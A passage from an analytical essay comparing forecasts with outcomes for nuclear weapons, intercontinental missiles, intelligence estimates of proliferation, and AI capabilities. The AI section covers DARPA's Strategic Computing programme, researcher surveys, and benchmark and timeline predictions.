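| October 1947 | General Earle Partridge | 15–20 years | 3–8 years too late |
| January 1949 | Colonel Millard Young | Before 1960, if the government paid | Correct |
| February 1954 | RAND | Before 1960 | Correct |
| February 1954 | Teapot Committee | 6–8 years | 1–3 years too late |

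None of these estimates proved too optimistic, unlike most of the weapons schedules and laser forecasts described earlier. Eaker's might have been, but no one could test it because the government did not make the effort he described. In 1947, after budget cuts, the Air Force cancelled its only long-range ballistic rocket, the MX-774, partly because it expected no tangible results for eight to ten years.

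Historians disagree about whether this was poor judgement. According to Gainor, Edmund Beard, another historian of the missile, thinks Air Force officers resisted a weapon whose value should have been obvious. Gainor thinks the technical objections were real. Even the companies that hoped to build the missile expected to need at least ten years, which supports his view. But pessimism also helped delay the missile, because a project that seemed far off received little money.

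### Which assumptions failed?

When the Air Force resumed work in January 1951, it asked for a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of its target half the time, according to Neufeld (1990), an official historian. Relative to its range, the missile would have to be about a thousand times more accurate than the V-2. RAND had just calculated that a ballistic rocket with this payload would weigh 1.3 million pounds.

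Nuclear physicists made both requirements unnecessary. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb, an 82-ton device, in November 1952. In March 1953, Edward Teller and John von Neumann told Air Force advisers that by 1960 such a bomb could weigh less than a ton and have the force of a million tons of TNT. That was about 50 times the power of the warhead then planned for the missile, now called Atlas.

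The Air Force set up the Teapot Committee under von Neumann to reconsider its long-range missiles. In February 1954 the committee proposed a warhead of about 1,500 pounds and an accuracy of two to three nautical miles. The Atlas missile could therefore be much smaller, and it eventually weighed about a quarter of a million pounds and had three engines. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the programme, said that under the 1951 requirements it would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines.

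The more powerful bomb explains only part of the relaxed accuracy requirement. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so a bomb 50 times as powerful has about 3.7 times the reach. This would justify relaxing the requirement from 1,500 feet to about 5,500 feet, slightly less than one nautical mile. The committee allowed a miss two to three times that large, which suggests that the original requirement was stricter than necessary. Gainor cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who suspected, without evidence, that the Air Force had copied it from the accuracy of bombers. The forecasters who thought guidance would take decades were partly judging the missile against an arbitrary standard.

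Bush's argument about scarce bombs also stopped applying. The United States had about 170 nuclear weapons in 1949 and about 1,700 in 1954, so losing one to an erratic missile mattered much less.

Another obstacle was the extreme heat a warhead encounters as it falls back through the atmosphere. Engineers had expected to need new materials, a sharply pointed nose, or wings to slow the warhead, but pointed noses melted in tests. In 1952 Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory, found that a blunt nose worked better because it pushed a shock wave ahead of it, which carried much of the heat into the air. In 1949 RAND had assumed that no startling new heat-resistant material would appear before 1960, but it had not considered that a different shape might make such a material less necessary.

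Guidance improved gradually, without a comparable breakthrough, while the accuracy requirement became easier to meet. Neufeld reports that by 1959 Atlas was considerably more accurate than the one nautical mile engineers had expected.

Atlas also arrived sooner than the Teapot Committee had forecast, mainly because the Air Force gave it top priority and a great deal of money. In 1954 Trevor Gardner, the official who had organised the committee, planned to spend $1.5 billion on Atlas over five years. For the 1958 budget year alone, the Air Force approved a request for $1.3 billion for its ballistic missiles, although by then it had others besides Atlas.

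The first deployment was also very small. A 1957 plan called for three launchers in July 1959 and four squadrons by October 1961. If the missile counts as having arrived only when it was deployed in useful numbers, the date would be around 1961, in the middle of the committee's range.

### Did engineers forecast better than eminent outsiders?

The people who had done the calculations usually gave better dates, but they had an easier task. Rutherford made his forecast 12 years before the bomb, and Bush made his 14 years before the missile. The MAUD Committee was looking less than three years ahead, and the Teapot Committee already knew about the hydrogen bomb and the blunt-nosed reentry vehicle. Some of the difference in accuracy must come from having later information.

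It is fairer to compare forecasts made at about the same time. In 1949 Bush wrote that long-range missiles would never be worth their cost. That January Colonel Young, who ran the Air Force's guided missile office, had said that the country could solve the problem before 1960 for $1–2 billion. Young was much closer, but he was partly lucky, since he did not know that a light hydrogen bomb would shrink the missile. Just before RAND and the Teapot Committee reported, the plan in force still assumed a heavier warhead and would not have produced a missile until about 1965.

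Direct experience did not guarantee a good forecast. Pat Hyland, a manager at an aircraft contractor who sat on the Pentagon's missile committee, wrote in 1950 that no missile with a range over 500 miles was likely to have adequate guidance for many years. He later joined the Teapot Committee, which recommended building the Atlas missile. Its members had learned that the missile no longer had to meet the old standard for guidance.

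Even the outsiders had relevant expertise. Bush was an engineer who had supervised a wide range of weapons research, and Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than almost anyone. Each made a reasonable judgement about one device, an improved V-2 for Bush and a proton accelerator for Rutherford, but extended it to every device that might do the same job. The physicists of 1939 calculated carefully but made a similar mistake, because they studied ordinary uranium. When an expert calls something impossible, it therefore helps to ask which version the expert analysed and which requirements could change.

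### Are these errors famous only because they were errors?

People remember Rutherford's and Bush's remarks because events contradicted them. A sceptic who dismissed a weapon that never appeared is unlikely to be quoted decades later, so these two cases cannot show how often experts wrongly dismiss new weapons.

Von Kármán's failed hope for nuclear-powered aircraft is an example. Anyone who had dismissed the idea in 1945 would have been right. Gainor writes that many experts in the late 1940s considered nuclear propulsion as promising as long-range ballistic missiles. In 1948 the Air Force cited its hopes for nuclear propulsion as one reason not to develop a long-range rocket. The aircraft programme cost more than $9 billion in 2011 prices, and a project to build a nuclear-powered missile ended in 1964.

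A fair sample would have to start from a list of proposals drawn up before anyone knew the results, perhaps the 28 missile programmes that the Army Air Forces had in 1946. Researchers would collect every dated forecast about each programme, from sceptics as well as supporters, and include the failures. They would also need to record how much money each forecast assumed, because a forecast is not necessarily wrong if the government stopped funding the work. By May 1947 the Air Force planned to keep only 12 missile programmes, largely because of budget cuts. No one seems to have done such a study.

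The atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile disprove the idea that a weapon must be decades away if a leading expert confidently calls it impossible. They also show how long a crash programme took after the decisive finding. The first atomic test came five years and four months after Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum, and the first intercontinental missiles entered service about six years after Teller and von Neumann predicted a light hydrogen bomb. These were two of the best-funded weapons projects in history, and both succeeded, so most others would probably take longer. Someone who knew about the findings would have had several years' warning, but governments kept both secret.

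## How well did intelligence agencies predict when rivals would have a weapon?

Intelligence agencies often missed the date by years, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. They were better at judging which countries wanted nuclear weapons. By the 1960s, almost nine in ten of the American agencies' testable judgements on that question were correct.

The table compares seven American forecasts, all from declassified or published official statements, with what happened.

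| Date | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | First Soviet atomic bomb most probably in mid-1953 | Test in August 1949 | Four years too late |
| August 1958 | Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1962 | About four launchers in 1961 | Far too many |
| October 1964 | 400–700 Soviet launchers in 1970 | About 1,300 | Far too few |
| November 1995 | No new country able to hit the 48 contiguous states with a missile before 2010 | First North Korean test of such a missile in July 2017 | Correct |
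| September 1999 | North Korea most likely able to do so by 2015 | The same test in July 2017 | About two years too early |
| November 2007 | Iran probably able to make enough uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015 | Able to do so within months by 2015 | Correct |
| July 2009 | No Chinese stealth fighters by 2020 | In service in 2017 | At least three years too late |

### The first Soviet bomb

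In 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb almost a year before that. A CIA memorandum written three weeks after the test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Some individuals were further off. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted the Soviet Union would take 20 years to match it, and that Truman thought it "never" would. Groves had predicted when his own first bombs would be ready to within about two weeks, but he knew that project in detail and very little about the Soviet one.

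A forecaster could have beaten all of these estimates by assuming that the Soviet Union would take about as long as the United States had. The US Army produced a bomb about three years after it took charge of the work in 1942. The Soviet Union began its full-scale effort in August 1945, so allowing it three or four years would have given a date of 1948 or 1949. Vannevar Bush, who was very wrong about long-range missiles, came close to this forecast. In September 1944, he and the chemist James Conant warned the war secretary that any country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years.

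American intelligence had done better against Germany, correctly concluding that its bomb project was far behind. The historian Vince Houghton attributes the difference to organisation, according to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*. Groves had controlled all the intelligence work on Germany, but nobody had the same authority over work on the Soviet Union. The agencies also thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and did not know that its spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb.

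### Soviet missiles

In August 1958, American intelligence agencies expected the first ten Soviet intercontinental missiles to be operational in 1959. They were nearly right about the technology, since the first missiles went on duty around the start of 1960. But they badly overestimated how many would follow. The missile was clumsy and slow to prepare, so Soviet leaders deployed only a few and waited for a better one. Americans worried about a "missile gap" until September 1961, when satellite photographs helped the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

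A few years later the agencies made the opposite mistake. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the quantitative race and were no longer trying to catch up. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

### New missile states

Critics in Congress thought the 1995 estimate was complacent and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld to review the threat. In July 1998 it reported that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to. It added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. Six weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but many took the launch as proof that the commission was right.

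The 1995 forecast held with seven years to spare. If North Korea had decided in 1998 to build the missile, the commission's five years would have ended in 2003, 14 years before the first test. But the commission gave no date, and outsiders do not know when North Korea decided, so nobody can score the commission's forecast. It was still a reasonable warning about how little notice the United States might get.

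The 1999 estimate, which followed the commission's report, fails under by-date scoring but passes easily under a 30% window. It was also more useful than some later advice. In Good Authority (2018), Alex Bollfrass, a researcher on nuclear intelligence, discusses a newspaper report that officials told President Trump he would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's development of a missile able to hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile less than six months after he took office. A test does not prove that a warhead would survive the flight, but the agencies had clearly expected slower progress.

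### Iran and China

Warnings about an Iranian bomb go back to at least 1992, when Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament, said Iran was three to five years from being able to make one. Iran did not have enough enriched uranium to produce the material for a bomb until around 2009, so he was more than ten years too early. Others gave similar warnings for decades.

The 2007 American estimate avoided this mistake by treating ability and intention separately. It concluded that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003, and gave a date only for when Iran could make enough enriched uranium for one. Iran's later progress fitted that date. By mid-2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the level used in weapons. Yet in March 2025 American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a bomb.

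Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made the forecast about China in a speech. He also expected China to have only a handful of stealth fighters by 2025. Four months later, a deputy commander of China's air force correctly predicted on television that such a fighter would enter service in eight to ten years. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011, and the country had more than 200 of them by 2025.

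### How often were nuclear estimates right?

As with Rutherford and Bush, the famous cases are not typical. In *Misestimation* (2014), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reviewed a fuller set of 17 cases in which a country had tried to develop nuclear weapons, counting Iraq separately before the 1991 Gulf War and before the 2003 invasion. They judged that American agencies had been right about three, overestimated nine and underestimated five, and called the record poor and biased towards overestimation. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier version covering 16 countries, attributed the bias mainly to American policy towards those countries.

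The evidence for a bias is weak, because if both kinds of error were equally likely, at least nine of 14 errors would fall on the same side about 42% of the time. Montgomery and Mount also used a strict standard for overestimates. They counted a 1959 judgement that France could test a bomb by that November as one, although France tested its bomb three months later, in February 1960.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) uses a larger sample of almost 200 judgements from American estimates between 1957 and 1966. The judgements were about whether countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so, usually within ten years, and close to 80% were correct. The next table shows the number of errors of each kind, calculated from the percentages in Miller's online appendix, alongside a naive baseline that always answers "no".

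| Period | Judgements | Correct | Correct if always "no" | False alarms | Missed programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 21 (49%) | 25 (58%) | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 135 (87%) | 100 (64%) | 8 | 13 |

In the 1950s the agencies did worse than someone who assumed that no country wanted a bomb. In the 1960s they did much better than that assumption, and misses came to outnumber false alarms among their errors. The judgements they stated as certain also became more reliable, with only 6 of 14 true in 1957–58 compared with 29 of 31 in 1960–66. Overconfidence persists in the profession, however. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines it among 2,000 national security officials.

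Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. In 1960 the CIA studied the validity of its 1958 estimate, and in 1961 an official post-mortem examined why the agencies had been slow to detect Israel's nuclear programme. The post-mortem recommended more collection, more sharing of information and closer attention to political motives. Accuracy had already risen by 1960, so neither the 1961 review nor President Kennedy's interest in the subject can have started the improvement. Spy satellites do not explain it well either, because they mostly photographed countries other than those where the estimates improved. Accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for countries that the agencies had made intelligence targets in 1958, after allowing for several other differences, but by only about 14 points for the rest.

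The sample has limits. Miller had to leave out about a fifth of the judgements because they used words such as "could" or "might". Many of the rest are about the same few countries, including 20 each on West Germany and Japan, so they are not independent. Most are also about intentions rather than dates. Judgements that named a period shorter than ten years were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right, after similar adjustments, so the agencies had the same trouble with timing as the forecasters in the Tauri Group's studies.

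Bollfrass reached a different conclusion about the direction of the errors, finding that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He compared American, British, West German and East German estimates from the Cold War. The American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the two German services were wrong about half the time.

Differences in method and focus partly explain why these results disagree. Montgomery and Mount gave one verdict for each case, whereas Bollfrass calculated how often estimates were right, so a single notorious error such as Iraq in 2003 counts for much less in his figures. Bollfrass also emphasises how far a country's programme had progressed, which secrecy tends to hide. Predictions about which countries will acquire nuclear weapons depend more on intentions, where false alarms are easier to make.

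Readers can also turn a cautious estimate into an alarming one. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, two American policy papers argued that other countries could follow (Schneider, 2020, *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation*). One estimate from this period mentioned up to ten more states. Officials treated these possibilities as firm predictions, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, thought further spread was "probably inevitable". Since then, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa has dismantled its own.

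Schneider considers that year's intelligence estimate equally gloomy, but Miller found 89% of its testable judgements correct. Both can be right, because Miller did not test the vague statements, which may have alarmed readers most.

### Long-range forecasts by outside experts

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Unlike most studies of old forecasts, the paper used probabilities that people had given in advance in answer to precise questions. Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them such specialists. The others were well-educated generalists.

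Forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The list left out countries such as Iceland that nobody suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. Of those listed, only India and Pakistan (both in 1998) and North Korea (in 2006) had tested and declared themselves nuclear powers by 2022.

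Tetlock and his colleagues graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. The first is to always forecast no chance of change. The second is to give every country the same probability, equal to the share that eventually declared, which nobody could have known in advance.

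| Horizon | Share that declared | No change | Same probability for all | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The specialists clearly beat both rules at 10 and 25 years. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare and that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away", and North Korea tested a bomb nine years later.

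This is encouraging, but it rests on three countries, two of which count twice because both rounds asked about them. Sceptics can also object that many of the cases were easy, such as Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists still did better when the comparison was limited to the countries that declared, or to those plus Iran. The forecasters also worked under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country and using a scale with no option between 0 and 10%.

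In the same project, specialists showed no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the science behind a bomb is better understood than the causes of secession. The nuclear questions were also about countries with known programmes, and a decision to acquire nuclear weapons usually takes years to carry out. India had already tested a device in 1974, so the question about India was mainly whether its policy would change. The result shows that specialists can rank familiar candidates 25 years ahead, but not that they could predict when a technology that nobody has built will arrive.

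### Why the errors point in different directions

Analysts can often see what a rival is able to build more easily than what it intends to build. If they assume the rival will build everything it can, they will predict too many weapons, as they did with Soviet missiles in 1958. But a rival's leaders can decide to build more than analysts expect, as happened in the 1960s.

Secrecy usually leads agencies to predict a later date than the actual one. Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and those that relied heavily on imports, even though spies might be expected to notice foreign purchases. International inspections of civilian nuclear sites improved the estimates by making it harder to work secretly nearby.

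Warning early is often politically safer than warning late. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its analysis of the Soviet Union, describes how analysts sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an overestimate would only lead the country to prepare more than it needed to. But overestimates can do more harm than that, as in 2003, when exaggerated estimates of Iraq's weapons helped lead to a war.

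Officials who want to save money have less reason to question a late date, just as those who want a bigger budget have less reason to question an early one. Gates made his forecast about China while he was trying to persuade Congress to stop buying the F-22, America's own stealth fighter, and a Chinese threat that was still years away helped his case. That doesn't mean he doubted the estimate.

An agency that has just been wrong may overcorrect. American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated it in 2002. Cullen Nutt argues in *Proof of the Bomb* (2019) that the 2002 error made them demand stronger proof about Syria in 2007. Israeli intelligence had recently underestimated Libya, so it was quicker to suspect Syria and discovered that the country was secretly building a reactor. American estimates of Soviet weapons seem to follow a similar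 pattern, since they predicted the first bomb too late, then overestimated Soviet missile numbers during the "missile gap", and then underestimated them in the 1960s. But a few such sequences could arise by chance, and Miller's results show that an agency can also learn from a mistake without overcorrecting.

These causes produce errors in both directions, so a reader cannot correct for them by shifting every date by the same amount. Moving every date later after the missile gap, for example, would have made the forecast about Chinese fighters even worse, because it was already too late.

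### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If an agency warns that a country will have a bomb in five years, and other governments respond with sanctions, sabotage or a security guarantee, the country may never build the bomb. The warning then looks like a false alarm even though it was correct when the agency gave it.

Gloomy forecasts have probably helped prevent some of the spread of nuclear weapons they predicted. Schneider finds that such forecasts twice led the United States to strengthen international efforts against proliferation. After India's nuclear test in 1974, fears of further spread led to secret talks among seven supplier countries and then to common rules on nuclear exports. American pressure also helped stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Miller argues that civilian nuclear power gives a country more technical ability to build a bomb, but it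 can also make such pressure easier to apply because a secret programme is easier to detect and sanctions are more costly.

A more doubtful example comes from the start of the Cold War. According to Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong*, after the shocks of the Korean War the US Air Force's chief of staff expected a Soviet attack within eight months. The United States built up its forces, and no attack came. The build-up may have deterred an attack, or the Soviet Union may never have planned one.

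A response by others can excuse a failed forecast only if there is evidence that the rival was really trying to build the weapon and that the response stopped or delayed it. The response must also have come before the forecast date and caused a long enough delay. Netanyahu's 1992 warning about Iran does not meet the timing condition. The United Nations first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and the computer worm that wrecked many of its centrifuges struck around 2010, long after the forecast dates. American pressure on Iran's foreign suppliers in the 1990s may have caused some delay, but probably not more than ten years. Later warnings are easier to excuse, because sanctions, sabotage, the 2015 nuclear agreement and the bombing of 2025 all came while Iran was able to make progress.

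Of the nine programmes that Montgomery and Mount thought American agencies had overestimated, those of Iran, Libya and North Korea are the most plausible cases of outside action making a forecast wrong. In 2003 Western agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. A 1994 agreement froze North Korea's production of plutonium for about eight years. Leaving out all three would leave six overestimates against five underestimates, so the apparent bias towards overestimation would almost vanish. Outside action doesn't excuse the 2002 estimate on Iraq, because inspections and sanctions had ended Iraq's programme years earlier and the analysts should already have allowed for them.

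This defence also fails for most of the false alarms of 1957–58, because the agencies are far more likely to have misread the countries involved than to have changed their plans by issuing warnings. The agencies wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions at least twice to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Miller's online appendix describes President Eisenhower, who received those estimates, as notably lax about the spread of nuclear weapons. The agencies had become much more accurate by 1960, while he was still in office and eight years before the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

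The defence does not excuse forecasts that gave too late a date, such as those about the first Soviet bomb and the Chinese fighter. Analysts can also rely on it less if they state what their forecasts assume. The 2007 estimate on Iran could be checked despite years of sanctions and sabotage, because it predicted when Iran would be able to make the uranium for a bomb without assuming that a bomb would inevitably follow.

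## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been so far?

Early forecasts of AI tended to be too optimistic, but most recent ones have been too pessimistic. The largest recent errors are in mathematics, where AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, more than 20 years before researchers expected a result of that kind. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have also been too low. The few checkable promises about military AI were mostly too optimistic, starting with those of a large American programme in the 1980s.

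### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 DARPA announced that it would create a new generation of "machine intelligence" over the following decade. It wanted computers that could see, understand speech and reason, and it suggested that armed forces might one day launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions. DARPA relied heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, and the Pentagon had spent about $1 billion by the time the programme ended in 1993.

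DARPA chose three applications, partly to win funding. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought it was foolish to specify applications so early. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would pay only for specific military systems with target dates.

| Application | What DARPA wanted | Result |
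|---|---|---|
| Battle management | Software to help naval commanders track forces and plan operations | In use at Pearl Harbor by 1987 |
| Pilot's associate | A "virtual crew member" that would revise mission plans and obey spoken commands | Worked in simulators but never entered service |
| Autonomous vehicle | A scout that could drive itself more than 30 miles, at up to almost 40 mph | Test vehicle far slower than the target |

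The battle management software cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes. Its developers installed computers near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and tested the software on the same data the staff received. It also had the easiest conditions, since it ran in a quiet room and did not need machine vision or steering.

The pilot's associate looked promising at first. In a 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, though it needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. The Air Force hoped to have it in aircraft within three years. Computing improved about as fast as DARPA had planned, so slow computers did not stop the project. Speech recognition also progressed well enough that DARPA never lowered its goal of a 10,000-word vocabulary. But by about 1991 it was clear that the software could not recognise certain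 manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. As with the Airborne Laser, forecasters were right about several components but not about the complete system.

DARPA had some warning that its targets for the vehicle might be too ambitious. Clinton Kelly, who helped define the three applications, asked experienced computer vision researchers what targets would be reasonable. He found their answers far too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them", then compromised when they objected. *Computer Intelligence*, a press article published during the programme, reported that the test vehicle moved at 3 mph and sometimes could not tell a log from a shadow. Time reported that the Pentagon hoped for 25 mph by the 1990s. The winner of DARPA's 2005 desert race, held 22 years after the plan, averaged only about 19 mph.

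DARPA also succeeded with DART, a tool for scheduling military transport that was not among the three applications. DART entered use in 1991, and one widely repeated estimate is that by 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous 30 years.

### How researchers' dates moved

Past AI researchers' optimism is easy to exaggerate. In a 2016 history of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Yet in a survey published in 1973, almost all the computer scientists surveyed thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. Muehlhauser also noticed that the typical forecast date had moved later by about a year each year, so human-level AI always seemed 10 to 50 years away. He suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may choose a date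 in that range because an earlier or later date feels overconfident.

More recently, the forecast dates have moved closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes three surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In the 2016 survey, the researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

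These years depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116. The form of the answer mattered too. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

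It is too early to score these forecasts, but a narrower one can already be compared with events. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take until 2050 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million reward. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a date of about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. In November, AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with guidance from a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The signed errors are −24 and −28 years,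 although by-date scoring would count both forecasts as right.

Some experts came closer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most bullish quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least bullish quarter gave 30%. Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

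### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so forecasts of benchmark scores are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, scored forecasts about the end of 2025 that 421 people made around the start of that year in a survey by the AI Digest. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. The last column of the table shows the actual improvement as a percentage of the predicted improvement, so a figure above 100% means respondents underestimated progress.

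| Benchmark | Type of problem | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score | Actual gain as share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
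| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

The group was almost exactly right about two benchmarks, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one. On Cybench, some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and others wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores for hacking. Epoch AI could not fully explain why progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than forecast.

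LEAP's panellists made worse forecasts for FrontierMath. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

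The 421 people in the AI Digest survey forecast FrontierMath better several months earlier, so a lack of information does not fully explain the panel's error. The AI Digest advertised its survey to people who follow AI closely, many of whom already expected fast progress. An average forecast from "experts" can therefore be too high or too low depending on who takes part.

Todd names two mistakes he made. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he did not know whether the faster trend would last, he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not fully appreciate how an exponential trend works. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a very large gain can come right after several years of tiny ones.

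His review covers 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. He has a stake in the result, because he is grading some of his own forecasts and had argued in March 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which describes a LEAP survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, provides independent evidence of the same error.

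The panellists in that survey predicted a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The best model could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours. The superforecasters also expected AI to reach eight hours sooner than the experts did, in 2028 instead of 2030, so Todd's ranking of the groups may not hold for newer forecasts.

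Some well-known forecasts were too optimistic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Events were therefore taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as in the scenario. But the forecasters had chosen 2027 as the most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later.

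Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also thought that progress in 2025 might be very fast, and had seen a reasonable case that models would manage eight-hour tasks with a 50% success rate by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found that the length of task that models could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. Progress was still well short of the case he had considered.

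### Work that AI does unaided

A model can do well on a benchmark without being able to do the job the benchmark represents. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, whose problems give quick feedback and rarely involve several tasks at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many simultaneous projects.

By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Todd had thought finding new results might be much harder for AI than solving FrontierMath's problems, which have known answers, but the gap was smaller than he expected. Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI, because a proof can be correct without anyone building or operating anything.

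Forecasts of how much AI would speed up software work were too high and then too low within a year. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up software research less than they had assumed in their scenario, mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start. In August the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November, but by that month they believed it had.

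Public figures have often been too optimistic about AI replacing workers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions whose dates have passed and grades only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site is anonymous and selects high-profile predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Still, the one correct prediction was about an exam, while three of the four misses were about people's jobs.

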